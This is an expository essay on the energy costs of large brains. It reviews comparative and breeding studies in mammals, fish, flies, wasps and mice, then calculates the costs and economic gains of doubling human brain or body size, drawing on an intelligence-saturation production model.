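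If a trade-off between brain and gut size is a general rule, mammals with large brains for their size should have small guts. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Isler tested this in 2011 on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found no negative correlation between brain size and the size of the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy, according to Cornélio and colleagues.

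Results outside mammals are more favourable to the expensive tissue hypothesis. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found that larger brains go with smaller guts among cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika. Researchers have also bred guppies for brain size to test the hypothesis.

Such correlations are hard to interpret. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a study that linked brain size to mating system in bats. The correlation between brain and testis size disappeared when researchers accounted for how the bats' bodies are adapted to foraging. Correlations can also hide a real trade-off. A species with a rich food supply can support a large brain and a large gut, while a species with a poor supply can support neither, so the two organs may increase in size together across species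 even if they compete within each animal.

Shirley Bezerra and colleagues scanned 70 healthy young women of South Asian ancestry to test whether, within humans, greater investment in the brain leads to less investment in muscle and organs such as the liver and heart. The estimated effect was −0.41, but the 95% interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so the result is compatible with a strong trade-off or with none. They had to leave out the gut because its movements blur the scans.

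The 2011 comparison of mammals did find one negative correlation. As *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports, mammals with larger brains tend to have smaller fat stores. Fat takes little energy to maintain, so having less of it would not directly save a species much. One explanation is that fat and larger brains are alternative ways to survive a food shortage. An animal can live off its fat or use its brain to find food that others miss.

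Other explanations start with diet. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) notes that humans eat much richer food than their size or resting needs would predict. But a rich diet is not always necessary for a relatively large brain. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) describes an extinct dwarf elephant in Sicily that ate only plants and had a brain at least five times as large as expected for its body.

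Another possibility is that the limit comes early in life, when the mother has to supply the energy. This is the maternal energy hypothesis, which Judaš and colleagues consider well supported for apes and humans. A mother can supply more energy by eating better food, feeding for longer each day or nursing for more months or years. Children can also grow slowly, which leaves more energy for the brain because a small body needs less food.

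### The brain's share from birth to adulthood

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for 20–25% of its resting metabolic rate, the rate at which an inactive animal uses energy. Judaš and colleagues put the brain's share of resting metabolic rate at about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. Sources agree fairly well on the share for human adults but not for children.

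Judaš and colleagues cite figures by the physician Malcolm Holliday that put the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 87% at birth and 44% at age five. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined scans of glucose use with scans of brain size and found instead that the share rose from 52.5% at birth to a childhood peak of about 66% in boys, and from 59.8% to about 65% in girls.

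Much of the difference probably depends on whether a gram of brain is assumed to use energy at the same rate at every age. If it did, the brain's share would be largest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body, and then fall, as it does in Holliday's figures. But *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a review of brain metabolism, reports that the rate of glucose use reaches the adult level only at about age two, climbs to twice that level at three or four, and stays there until about nine. A calculation that used the adult rate throughout would therefore overestimate the share for newborns and underestimate it for five-year-olds, which matches the direction of both disagreements.

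The estimate of the brain's share of energy also depends on whether glucose or oxygen is measured. According to the same review, a six-year-old's brain uses only 25% more oxygen than a young adult's. If children's brains take up glucose that they don't burn completely with oxygen, a share based on glucose overstates the energy released. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) mentions an argument that the childhood peak might be up to 30% lower when measured by oxygen instead of glucose. A 30% reduction would lower the 66% share to 46%, close to Holliday's 44%. However, *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* disputes that children's brains use much extra glucose without oxygen.

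Better data would help settle this, but measuring glucose use exposes children to radiation. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* notes that most studies have therefore scanned young patients, such as children with epilepsy. Aronoff and colleagues avoided radiation by measuring blood flow to the brain in 42 healthy children. Flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the 5.2 years that Kuzawa and colleagues found for glucose use. This supports the timing of the peak more than its height, because Aronoff and colleagues estimated glucose use from blood flow with a formula from an earlier study.

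Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children gain weight most slowly at the age when the brain uses most glucose, and that growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. They take this as support for the view that slow growth frees energy for the brain. The pattern is suggestive, but many things change between birth and puberty, and two of them can move in opposite directions without a trade-off between them. In the blood-flow study, children with more flow than usual for their age were not leaner than others. The sample was small and the measure was body mass index instead of growth, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

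Energy use per neuron also changes with age. A five-year-old has about as many neurons as an adult, but Aronoff and colleagues say that the brain uses twice as much glucose at its childhood peak as in adulthood. They attribute this mainly to synapses, the connections between neurons, which children produce in excess and later lose. The figure of 6 kcal per billion neurons is therefore an average for adults, and a neuron with more active connections uses more energy.

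### Whether nerve tissue can become cheaper

If the energy a neuron uses can change within a lifetime, evolution might be able to lower it. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*. They measured how much oxygen the brains of 11 ant species use by removing each brain intact, keeping it in a nutrient solution for about an hour and recording how fast the oxygen in the solution ran down. They measured the resting metabolic rate of the whole body in other ants from the same species.

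The brain's share of resting metabolism ranged from 38% in one small-bodied species to 6% in *Pogonomyrmex rugosus*, the species with the largest workers. A gram of brain used about ten times as much energy in the smallest species as in the largest. The *P. rugosus* brain weighs 0.229 milligrams, twice as much as that of its relative *P. occidentalis*, but uses slightly less energy in total (1.64 microwatts compared with 1.76).

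Ant species on more recent branches of the family tree tended to have brain tissue that used less energy per gram. Perl and colleagues interpret this as selection for "frugality", because a species with a large brain gains more from saving energy. They also suggest the reverse explanation, that small ants need more active brains to do the same jobs as large ants with less tissue. The first explanation implies that brains became more energy-efficient, but under the second, large ants may get less work out of each gram, and a given ability may still take as much energy as before.

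The measurements are also per gram, not per neuron. In Herculano-Houzel's mammals, a gram of human brain uses about a third as much glucose as a gram of mouse brain, but it also contains only a third as many neurons, so each neuron uses nearly the same amount. Large ants might likewise have fewer neurons per gram, although it would take a very large difference to explain a tenfold gap. Counting the neurons in these 11 species would show how much of the gap comes from lower energy use per neuron.

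## Experiments in which brain and body compete for energy

Experiments offer more control than comparisons between species. Researchers have asked people to use their brains and muscles hard at the same time, and have bred fish, insects and mice for one trait to see what happens to their other traits.

### Rowing and memorising at the same time

Longman, Stock and Wells (2017), in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, tested 62 male student rowers at the University of Cambridge. Each man took three tests, a week apart and in varying order. In one, he rowed as hard as he could for three minutes on a rowing machine. In another, he looked at 75 words for three minutes and then had five minutes to write down as many as he could remember. In the third, he rowed for three minutes with a list of words in front of the machine, then wrote down the words he remembered. He never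 saw the same list twice.

The rowers did worse at both tasks when they did them at the same time. Their average power fell from 389.9 to 340.2 watts, and the average number of words they remembered fell from 29.1 to 26.3. On average, a rower's power fell by 12.6% and the number of words he remembered fell by 9.7%. If the true percentage drops were equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

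Word recall fell less than power output, which Longman and colleagues took as support for the "selfish brain hypothesis", the idea that the brain gets the glucose it needs before the muscles do. They suggested that brain and muscle compete for glucose and oxygen in the blood, but they measured only recall and power, and called the mechanism "unclear".

I don't think the two percentages can be compared in this way. Watts and words have no common unit, and reasonable changes in the scoring reverse the result. Power on a rowing machine rises with the cube of speed, so a 12.6% loss of power is only about a 4.4% loss of speed. Similarly, if anyone can remember ten of the words with almost no effort, only the words beyond ten measure hard mental work, and counting only those makes the percentage loss in recall larger.

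| Scoring | Loss in rowing | Loss in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and words | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| Speed and words | about 4.4% | 9.7% |
| Watts and words beyond the first ten | 12.6% | about 15% |
| Standard deviations (the typical spread between rowers) | 1.4 | 0.85 |

Rowing performance fell more than memory in the first and last rows of the table, but less in the middle two. Both scores clearly fell, but the experiment does not clearly show that the brain was better protected than the body.

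Divided attention could explain why both fell. The rowers had to read and memorise words while rowing as hard as they could, and people often do worse at two tasks at once even when neither is tiring. The rowers also had to recall the words straight after an exhausting row, when they were probably out of breath.

A simple transfer of energy from muscle to brain is unlikely, because the muscles' energy use fell by much more than the brain's would have risen. A brain that uses 516 kcal a day runs on about 25 watts. The rowers' output fell by 50 watts, and because muscles turn only about a quarter of their fuel into movement, they were burning roughly 200 watts less. Even an implausible doubling of the brain's energy use during memorising would account for only about an eighth of that. Working muscles also supply the brain with some fuel during hard exercise by releasing lactate, which neurons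 can burn. A momentary shortage of oxygen or glucose remains possible, but confirming it would require measurements.

The rowers who kept more of their power also tended to keep more of their word recall (a correlation of 0.30). If brain and muscle had been dividing a fixed supply of energy, we would expect the opposite. This isn't decisive, because fitter or more practised rowers might cope better with both tasks. A better test would keep the memory task and the need for attention the same while varying how hard the rowers pull, or give some of them extra glucose.

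### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments avoid the problem of attention because they change the animals instead of the task. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) started with three stocks of 75 pairs of guppies, a small freshwater fish. They let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents to weigh their brains. They then bred one set of lines from the offspring of parents with large brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of parents with small ones.

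After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains 9% larger than those of the small-brained fish. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

To test learning, the researchers put cards with two or four symbols at either end of a tank and fed the fish only at the end with the right number. They then took the food away and recorded which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females. Males showed no such difference, but food may have been a poor incentive for them. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) instead put females at the end of a maze, and large-brained males learned the route faster than small-brained males.

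The large-brained fish also produced fewer offspring and, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males.

A smaller gut might not matter if the fish ate more or digested their food better. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) found no significant difference in either, although the test was weak. Large-brained females ate an average of 47 food pellets per meal and small-brained females 37, but intake varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks but caught up as adults. Males grew at the same rate whatever their brain size.

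The greatest disadvantage of a larger brain appeared later in life. In *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019), large-brained guppies of both sexes died 22% sooner than small-brained ones in tanks without predators. But *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that in tanks with predators, large-brained females survived better, by 13.5%. Whether a larger brain benefits a guppy overall therefore depends on its likely causes of death.

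Large-brained females were slightly heavier than small-brained ones in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, and *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that brain size and male sexual traits increased together. If brain tissue competed equally with every other part of the body, these traits should have shrunk as well.

### Whether the guppies had really become cleverer

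The biologists Healy and Rowe argued that the number test might have measured something other than learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) responded in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Healy and Rowe had suggested that small-brained fish had not eaten during training, and so had no chance to connect the symbols with food. But the fish got no other food during the experiment, and the researchers removed the leftovers after each session, so they knew that every fish had eaten. Healy and Rowe had also suggested that large-brained fish preferred four symbols to two regardless of training, but untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference.

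The objection about hunger is harder to dismiss. If a large brain needs more food, a fish that has one might try harder in a test that offers food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that large-brained females were no keener to eat a new kind of pellet, but they had tested only 24 fish. The maze experiment is better evidence, because the males in it were looking for mates rather than food.

Later tests had mixed results. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 female fish to find food under either a red or a yellow disc. Large-brained fish were no better at learning the first colour. They scored 98% on the last day of training and small-brained fish scored 93%, a difference well within chance. The researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch.

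Large-brained fish improved faster after the correct colour changed, but they made more mistakes on the first trial after the change. Boussard and colleagues interpret these mistakes as a sign of better memory, because the fish were still choosing the colour that had been correct before a two-day break. Fish that were slow to abandon an old habit would make the same mistakes, but they should also have been slower to relearn.

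Neither group worked out that the colours would keep switching. An animal that grasps this can change its choice after a single mistake, so it gets better with each switch, but both groups of guppies got worse. More neurons seem to have improved some kinds of learning without giving the fish a new strategy.

A second breeding programme selected guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain. According to *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species*, third-generation males with a larger telencephalon did better on a test of self-control. Females from the two sets of lines did not differ in their scores, but the breeding had not produced a difference in their telencephalon size either, so this is only weak evidence against a link between telencephalon size and self-control. Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm worked on most of the studies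 of brain-size lines, so it would help if another group bred its own fish.

### Flies and wasps bred for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for learning itself, whereas the guppy researchers had selected for brain size in the hope of better learning. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), they offered flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, with bitter quinine added to one. Hours later they offered both jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Only flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter would reliably lay on the other one. Within 20 generations the flies learned faster and remembered for longer.

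Fruit flies bred to learn better did worse in other ways, even when they had nothing to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that the larvae of such flies competed less well for scarce food. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies bred for learning lived 15% shorter lives on average than unselected flies. They also tested flies that other selection had made long-lived, and these learned almost 40% worse when young. A trade-off that appears in both directions is unlikely to be an accident. But flies bred for learning developed as quickly as the others, survived to adulthood as often and tolerated drying out equally well, so the harm was limited to particular traits.

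Using the ability to learn may also reduce egg-laying. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, kept flies on a slightly poor diet for 24 days and trained some of them to avoid pineapple and orange on alternate days. From about day 12, trained flies from lines bred for good learning laid progressively fewer eggs than untrained flies from the same lines. Unselected flies, which barely learned anything, showed no such decline after the same training, so the bitter taste used in training did not cause the decline by itself.

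Mery and Kawecki offer energy as one of two explanations. The other is that memories of conflicting lessons build up and make it harder for a fly to decide where to lay its eggs. This second explanation has a good chance of being right, because every lesson contradicted the one before. The flies' learning scores also fell in the second half of the experiment, as we would expect if old memories were interfering. Teaching the same lesson every day would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

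*Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies evolved to be worse at learning as they adapted to a poor diet over many generations.

Other experiments found no clear trade-off. In *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) crossed 12 inbred lines of flies in every combination and found no genetic link between learning and survival on poor food or after infection. With only 12 lines, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

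Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Ten generations of selective breeding raised its score for remembering a colour from 23 to 34, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The better learners did not have larger brains, and they showed no clear loss of fat, body size or eggs. Their death rate was 22% higher, but the 95% interval ran from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the data are compatible with a large increase or with none. After Liefting and colleagues stopped selecting for learning, the ability declined only slowly. If it had greatly reduced survival or reproduction, it should have disappeared quickly, at least if laboratory conditions were hard enough for the disadvantage to matter.

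### Mice bred for a higher metabolic rate

Leslie Aiello, who co-developed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, was cautious about applying the first guppy results to other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she asked for similar work on mammals such as mice. A Polish group has since published work of this kind, but selected the animals for energy use instead of brain size.

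Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, used mice bred for a high or low resting metabolic rate relative to body mass. The high line used 50% more energy at rest than the low line. Its mice had larger livers, hearts and kidneys for their size, but not larger brains. They also learned better in two tests the group published in 2022, one with rewards and one in which the mice had to recognise a signal for something unpleasant. Greater hunger might explain the better results with rewards, but it would not easily explain those in the second test.

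The 2025 study looked for the reason in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories. It was the same size in all the mice, but in the high line it differed in three ways:

- Neurons were packed more densely than in unselected mice, though not significantly more densely than in the low line.
- In the region where signals enter the hippocampus, neurons had more dendritic spines (the small bumps through which they receive signals) than in the low line.
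- The tissue contained more cytochrome c oxidase, an enzyme that cells use to get energy with oxygen. This suggests that the neurons were using more energy.

The evidence for these differences is thin. The experiment had only one high line and one low line, with four unselected lines for comparison. Mice from the same line are closely related, so for most tests the researchers counted lines instead of individual mice. On that basis, the difference in neuron density only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Counting each mouse separately would have given p < 0.001, which they rightly call erroneous. A chance genetic change in the one high line could also have produced some of the differences, although the researchers calculated that the gap in spines was too large to have arisen this way.

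If the result holds up, a mammal can learn better without a larger brain, by using more energy in the same volume of brain tissue. The high-line mice did not obviously divert this energy from their other organs, since several of those were larger. They used more energy overall, so in the wild they would have to find more food.

### Trade-offs and ceilings

A trade-off shows only that an animal on a given energy budget has to give up some of one thing to get more of another. Most of these experiments kept the budget fairly tight, so they don't show what the animals could do with more food. Mery and Kawecki limited their flies' food partly because trade-offs are easier to detect under stress. Kotrschal and colleagues reared their guppies on enough food for about 60% of the maximum growth rate. With unlimited food, the large-brained females might have grown as fast as the others.

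The growth in guppy brain size slowed over the generations. The gap between the lines was 9% in the second generation, up to 14% in the third, 13.6% in the fourth according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, and 15.4% in the fifth. The slowdown could reflect an energy limit, but it may instead have occurred because a breeding programme that starts with a few hundred fish can use up its most useful genetic differences. These gaps are also tiny compared with the 1,200-fold difference in neuron numbers between a mouse and a human.

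The experiments also don't show the shape of the curve relating energy use to learning ability. Most of them compare two groups, and any of the three curves can pass through two points. To find the shape, researchers would have to breed lines of animals to several levels of learning ability and measure how much food each level requires. To look for a ceiling, they would also have to keep supplying more food as the animals' needs grew, and bring in new genetic variation, until learning stopped improving despite both.

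## What doubling a brain and doubling a body would cost and gain

Nobody has come close to doubling a mammal's brain by breeding, so the extra resources a human would need can only be calculated. The calculation compares an adult who weighs 70 kg and has 86 billion neurons with two imaginary relatives. One has 172 billion neurons and the same body, and the other has the same brain and a 140 kg body of the same proportions.

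### The food bill

The table uses the formulas from Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's feeding model. The last row uses the fixed yield of 500 kcal an hour from the reply by Cornélio and colleagues.

| | Ordinary adult | Twice the neurons | Twice the body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for the body (kcal per day) | 1,694 | 1,694 | 2,849 |
| Energy for the brain (kcal per day) | 516 | 1,032 | 516 |
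| Total (kcal per day) | 2,210 | 2,726 | 3,365 |
| Hours of feeding at a wild primate's rate | 9.3 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| Hours of feeding at 500 kcal an hour | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The second brain needs 516 kcal a day and the second 70 kg of body needs 1,155. The last two rows give different answers about which relative is harder to feed, because in the original model a heavier animal also gathers food faster. Someone who buys food could easily afford either, since about 150 grams of dry rice a day would supply the second brain.

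A five-year-old boy's brain takes 46–66% of his resting energy, depending on the estimate, so a second brain would raise his resting needs by at least twice the 23% shown for the adult in the table. Parents who had to gather all their food might struggle to supply the extra energy for years.

### Longer wires

Doubling a brain's volume makes it 26% longer in every direction, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Signals then have farther to travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, so a signal that now takes 20 milliseconds to cross the brain would take about 25. The same arithmetic roughly fits real animals. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that an elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's and that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, compared with the 171 times that cube-root scaling would give.

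Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. To cancel the 26% delay, each long axon would have to be 59% wider, and because it would also be 26% longer, it would use twice as much energy. The volume grows even more. If every neuron keeps its long-distance connections, the doubled brain has twice as many long axons, and at the new length and width they fill 6.3 times their old volume. Axons insulated with myelin, a fatty sheath, gain more speed from extra width, so their volume grows about fourfold. The rest of the brain has only doubled in volume, so the wiring pushes it apart and makes the distances even longer.

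Large brains avoid much of this by having fewer direct connections between distant regions. Neurons that do similar jobs sit together in densely connected areas, and the left and right halves specialise. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that these features are ways of coping with the wiring problem, not signs of greater intelligence. Having fewer direct connections may also do harm. Edward Bullmore's group at Cambridge measured brain signals in 29 healthy people and found that those whose brain regions communicated most directly had the best working memory. The sample was small and the result is only a correlation, but a 2014 brain-scanning study similarly linked short paths in the brain to higher IQ.

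Energy use per neuron does not rise from mouse to human in Herculano-Houzel's six species, even though larger brains have longer wiring and communication takes about four fifths of the energy used in the human cortex. This may be because large brains limit their long connections and their neurons fire less often. The figure of 516 kcal for the second brain assumes that this pattern continues beyond 86 billion neurons, where her sample has no data.

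### Why the neurons cannot simply shrink

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances and let the extra 86 billion fit inside an ordinary skull, but noise is the obstacle to shrinking them. Neurons produce electrical pulses with ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in the cell's surface, and the random jostling of molecules can open a channel at the wrong moment. This hardly matters in a thick axon, where a pulse starts only when many channels open together, but a thin axon has room for so few channels that a single accidental opening can start a pulse.

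Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Packing twice as many neurons into the same space would make each one 21% narrower, so a 200-nanometre axon would shrink to 159. Stiffer ion channels would misfire less but need more energy to open.

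In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, Laughlin says this is more likely to lead to diminishing returns than to a hard limit on what brains can do. Each further investment in the brain would be less worthwhile than the last.

If the neurons can't shrink, doubling the brain requires a bigger head. A newborn's head is about 9.5 cm wide, and one with twice the brain volume would be about 12 cm wide, probably too wide for most mothers to deliver without surgery. Babies could instead be born with heads of the usual size and do more of their growing afterwards, but they would be helpless for longer. Heat is a smaller problem. The adult brain would give off 50 watts instead of 25, and its blood supply would have to double to carry the heat away, but the body already gets rid of more than 1,000 watts when rowing at full effort.

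### Primate brains and rodent brains

In primates, brain mass rises in proportion to the number of neurons. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. A human brain with twice as many neurons would weigh about 2.8 kg if it followed this pattern. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, so brain mass rises roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of neurons. Doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only 60% more neurons, and doubling the neurons takes about 2.8 times the mass.

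The difference becomes enormous at human scale. Scientific American gives 45 kg as the weight of a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons. By the same scaling rule, one with 172 billion would weigh about 125 kg, more than most people. Rodent and primate neurons use nearly the same energy, so the 45 kg brain might need no more food than a human one, although the article says that so much brain would be ruinous to feed. The rodent would be ruined instead by the larger body it needed to carry the brain and by the slow signals inside the brain.

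### Sixty years of learning, or thirty, or twenty

A larger brain might also need more time to learn. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) bases this idea on artificial neural networks, where the compute needed for full training rises with the square of the number of adjustable parameters. These correspond roughly to the strengths of the connections between neurons. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, Gros argues, one twice as large would take 2² = 4 times as long, or 60 years. He adds that networks improve little during most of their training and quickly near the end, so a person with the larger brain would be behind ordinary people for the first 40 to 50 years. Evolution would then have had little reason to double the brain. Gros offers this as a hypothesis and allows that energy may have been the real limit.

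The step from compute to years is a mistake, or at least needs another assumption. Compute is the number of calculations per second multiplied by the number of seconds. A brain with twice as many neurons, all working at the same time, does about twice as many calculations per second, so it can do four times the compute in twice the time, or 30 years. The rule has a square in it because a larger network does more arithmetic on each example and also trains on more examples. Only the extra examples take a brain longer, because the extra neurons do the extra arithmetic at the same time as the old ones do theirs.

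Even 30 years may be an overestimate. The rule describes how to get the best result from a given amount of computing, but a large network can still do better than a small one when both see the same number of examples. Differences between ordinary people also count against Gros's version. By the square rule, a child with a brain 10% larger than average would need 21% longer to learn, or about 18 years instead of 15, and a three-year gap between classmates would be easy to notice.

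Comparison with other primates suggests that learning time rises more slowly, closer to the square root of the number of neurons than to its square. A macaque has 6.4 billion neurons, about a thirteenth of the human number, and matures at about four years old. If learning time rose with the square, a macaque would mature in about a month. With a square root, the person with the doubled brain would mature at 21. The comparison is rough because animals also need time to grow their bodies, and evolution favors early maturity in species whose members often die young.

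The answer matters because each year spent learning leaves one less year for work. The table assumes that everyone finishes learning before starting work and stops working at 65.

| Assumption | Years of learning | Years of work | Yearly output needed to match an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time rises with the square of brain size (Gros) | 60 | 5 | 10 times |
| The larger brain also calculates twice as fast | 30 | 35 | 1.4 times |
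| Time rises as it does from macaques to humans | 21 | 44 | 1.1 times |
| Both brains learn from the same experience | 15 | 50 | 1 time |

Gros also gives a formula for the gain. For two fully trained networks A and B with N_A and N_B parameters, the relative performance P_A/(P_A + P_B) is roughly N_A/(N_A + N_B). A network twice as large as its rival therefore scores about two thirds, which means it wins two games out of three if the formula describes the chance of winning a game. On Gros's numbers, that advantage might well justify 21 years of learning, but hardly 60.

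### Why twice the body is less than twice the strength

A muscle's force depends mostly on its cross-sectional area, which determines how many fibres pull side by side. Making the muscle longer doesn't make it pull harder. Doubling a body's mass without changing its proportions multiplies every length by 1.26 and every cross-section by 1.26², or 1.59. A person who is 1.75 metres tall and can lift 100 kg would become 2.2 metres tall and able to lift 159 kg. Strength per kilogram of body mass would fall by 21%, making climbing and pull-ups harder.

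Some kinds of work gain more than lifting force does. The longer muscles also pull over a longer distance, so each full pull does about twice as much work. Work over a whole day depends on how fast the body can turn food into movement, which rises by a factor of 1.68 under Kleiber's law.

Food needs therefore rise fairly gently with strength. To double lifting force, a 70 kg person would have to grow to 198 kg, and the food needs of the body, excluding the brain, would rise 2.2 times. With an ordinary brain, this larger person would eat about 4,210 kcal a day. Two ordinary people would together be just as strong but would eat slightly more, 4,420 kcal, because they have two brains to feed. Bones would become a problem before food did. The load on each square centimetre of bone is 26% greater at 140 kg than at 70 kg, and 41% greater at 198 kg, which was one of Good's reasons for thinking that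 people can't grow much taller.

A larger body may also place more demands on the nervous system, because it has more skin to sense and more muscle to control. Across mammals, brain mass rises roughly as the ¾ power of body mass. Biologists have used the encephalization quotient, the ratio of a species' brain mass to the mass this rule predicts, as a rough guide to intelligence. Humans score 7.5 and monkeys up to 4.8. Doubling a person's body without changing the brain would lower the score to about 4.5, below the highest monkey score, but the person would probably not think like a monkey. A review by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke found that the number of neurons in the cortex, together with the speed of their signals, predicts intelligence across species better than the encephalization quotient does. By that measure, doubling the body would reduce intelligence little or not at all.

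### What the extra thinking and lifting are worth

Physical work mostly adds up worker by worker. In a removal firm with 10,000 workers, one person with a doubled body and 1.59 times the usual strength adds as much lifting as 0.59 of a worker. If someone with a doubled brain designs a harness that lets everyone carry 1% more, the firm gains as much as it would from 100 extra workers. A harness that improved everyone's lifting by about 0.006% would match the gain from the doubled body. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others.

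This advantage has limits. If an ordinary designer would have invented the harness a year later, the doubled brain adds only one year of its benefits. Many decisions also help just one person once, such as a nurse's choice of treatment for a patient. The benefits of such thinking add up worker by worker, as those of lifting do.

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu have a formula for combining the two kinds of work. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), they write output as

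Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *P* is physical input and *I* is the input of intelligence, from people or machines. The weight τ measures how much physical input matters. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

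Kording and Marinescu's standard values are τ = 0.2 and an elasticity of 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling intelligence lowers *I*^ρ from 1 to 0.63 and the bracket from 1 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.704, which raises output from 1 to 1.69. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Weight of physical input (τ) | Elasticity | Output with intelligence doubled | Output with physical input doubled | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence | Ceiling if only intelligence grows |
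|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.69 | 1.12 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.69 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 1.16 | 487 | none |

For one person, the weight depends on the job. For an office worker with τ = 0.2, a doubled body with 1.59 times the strength would raise output by about 9%, and a doubled brain would match that if it improved the worker's thinking by 11%. For a furniture mover with τ = 0.8, the doubled body would raise output by 43%, which is more than any increase in intelligence alone could achieve, since its ceiling is 40%. That ceiling holds only while the mover uses the same body and tools and keeps any good ideas private. A mover who invented a better trolley would change *P* for everyone.

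The elasticity makes little difference for a doubling but a large one for a thousandfold increase. With τ = 0.2, a doubling brings output to 1.69 with complements and 1.76 with substitutes, while a thousandfold increase brings it to 10.5 with complements and 487 with substitutes. People who agree about the value of a slightly cleverer colleague can therefore disagree widely about the value of superintelligence.

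### When thinking has to wait for hands

Kording and Marinescu call the ceiling "intelligence saturation". Kording explained it to Penn Today with the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person might plan the job better and finish sooner, but moving the books by hand still takes a minimum amount of time.

The philosopher Max More made a related argument in a 1998 debate about the Singularity. He pointed out that even a superhuman machine would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robots came first. He expected progress to speed up a great deal, but without a sudden break.

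Suppose a research project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of laboratory work. With infinitely fast thinking it would still take 20 days, so progress can become at most five times as fast. Because the two times add up, the inputs are complements, and the calculation matches Kording and Marinescu's formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the lowest value they try for its two inputs.

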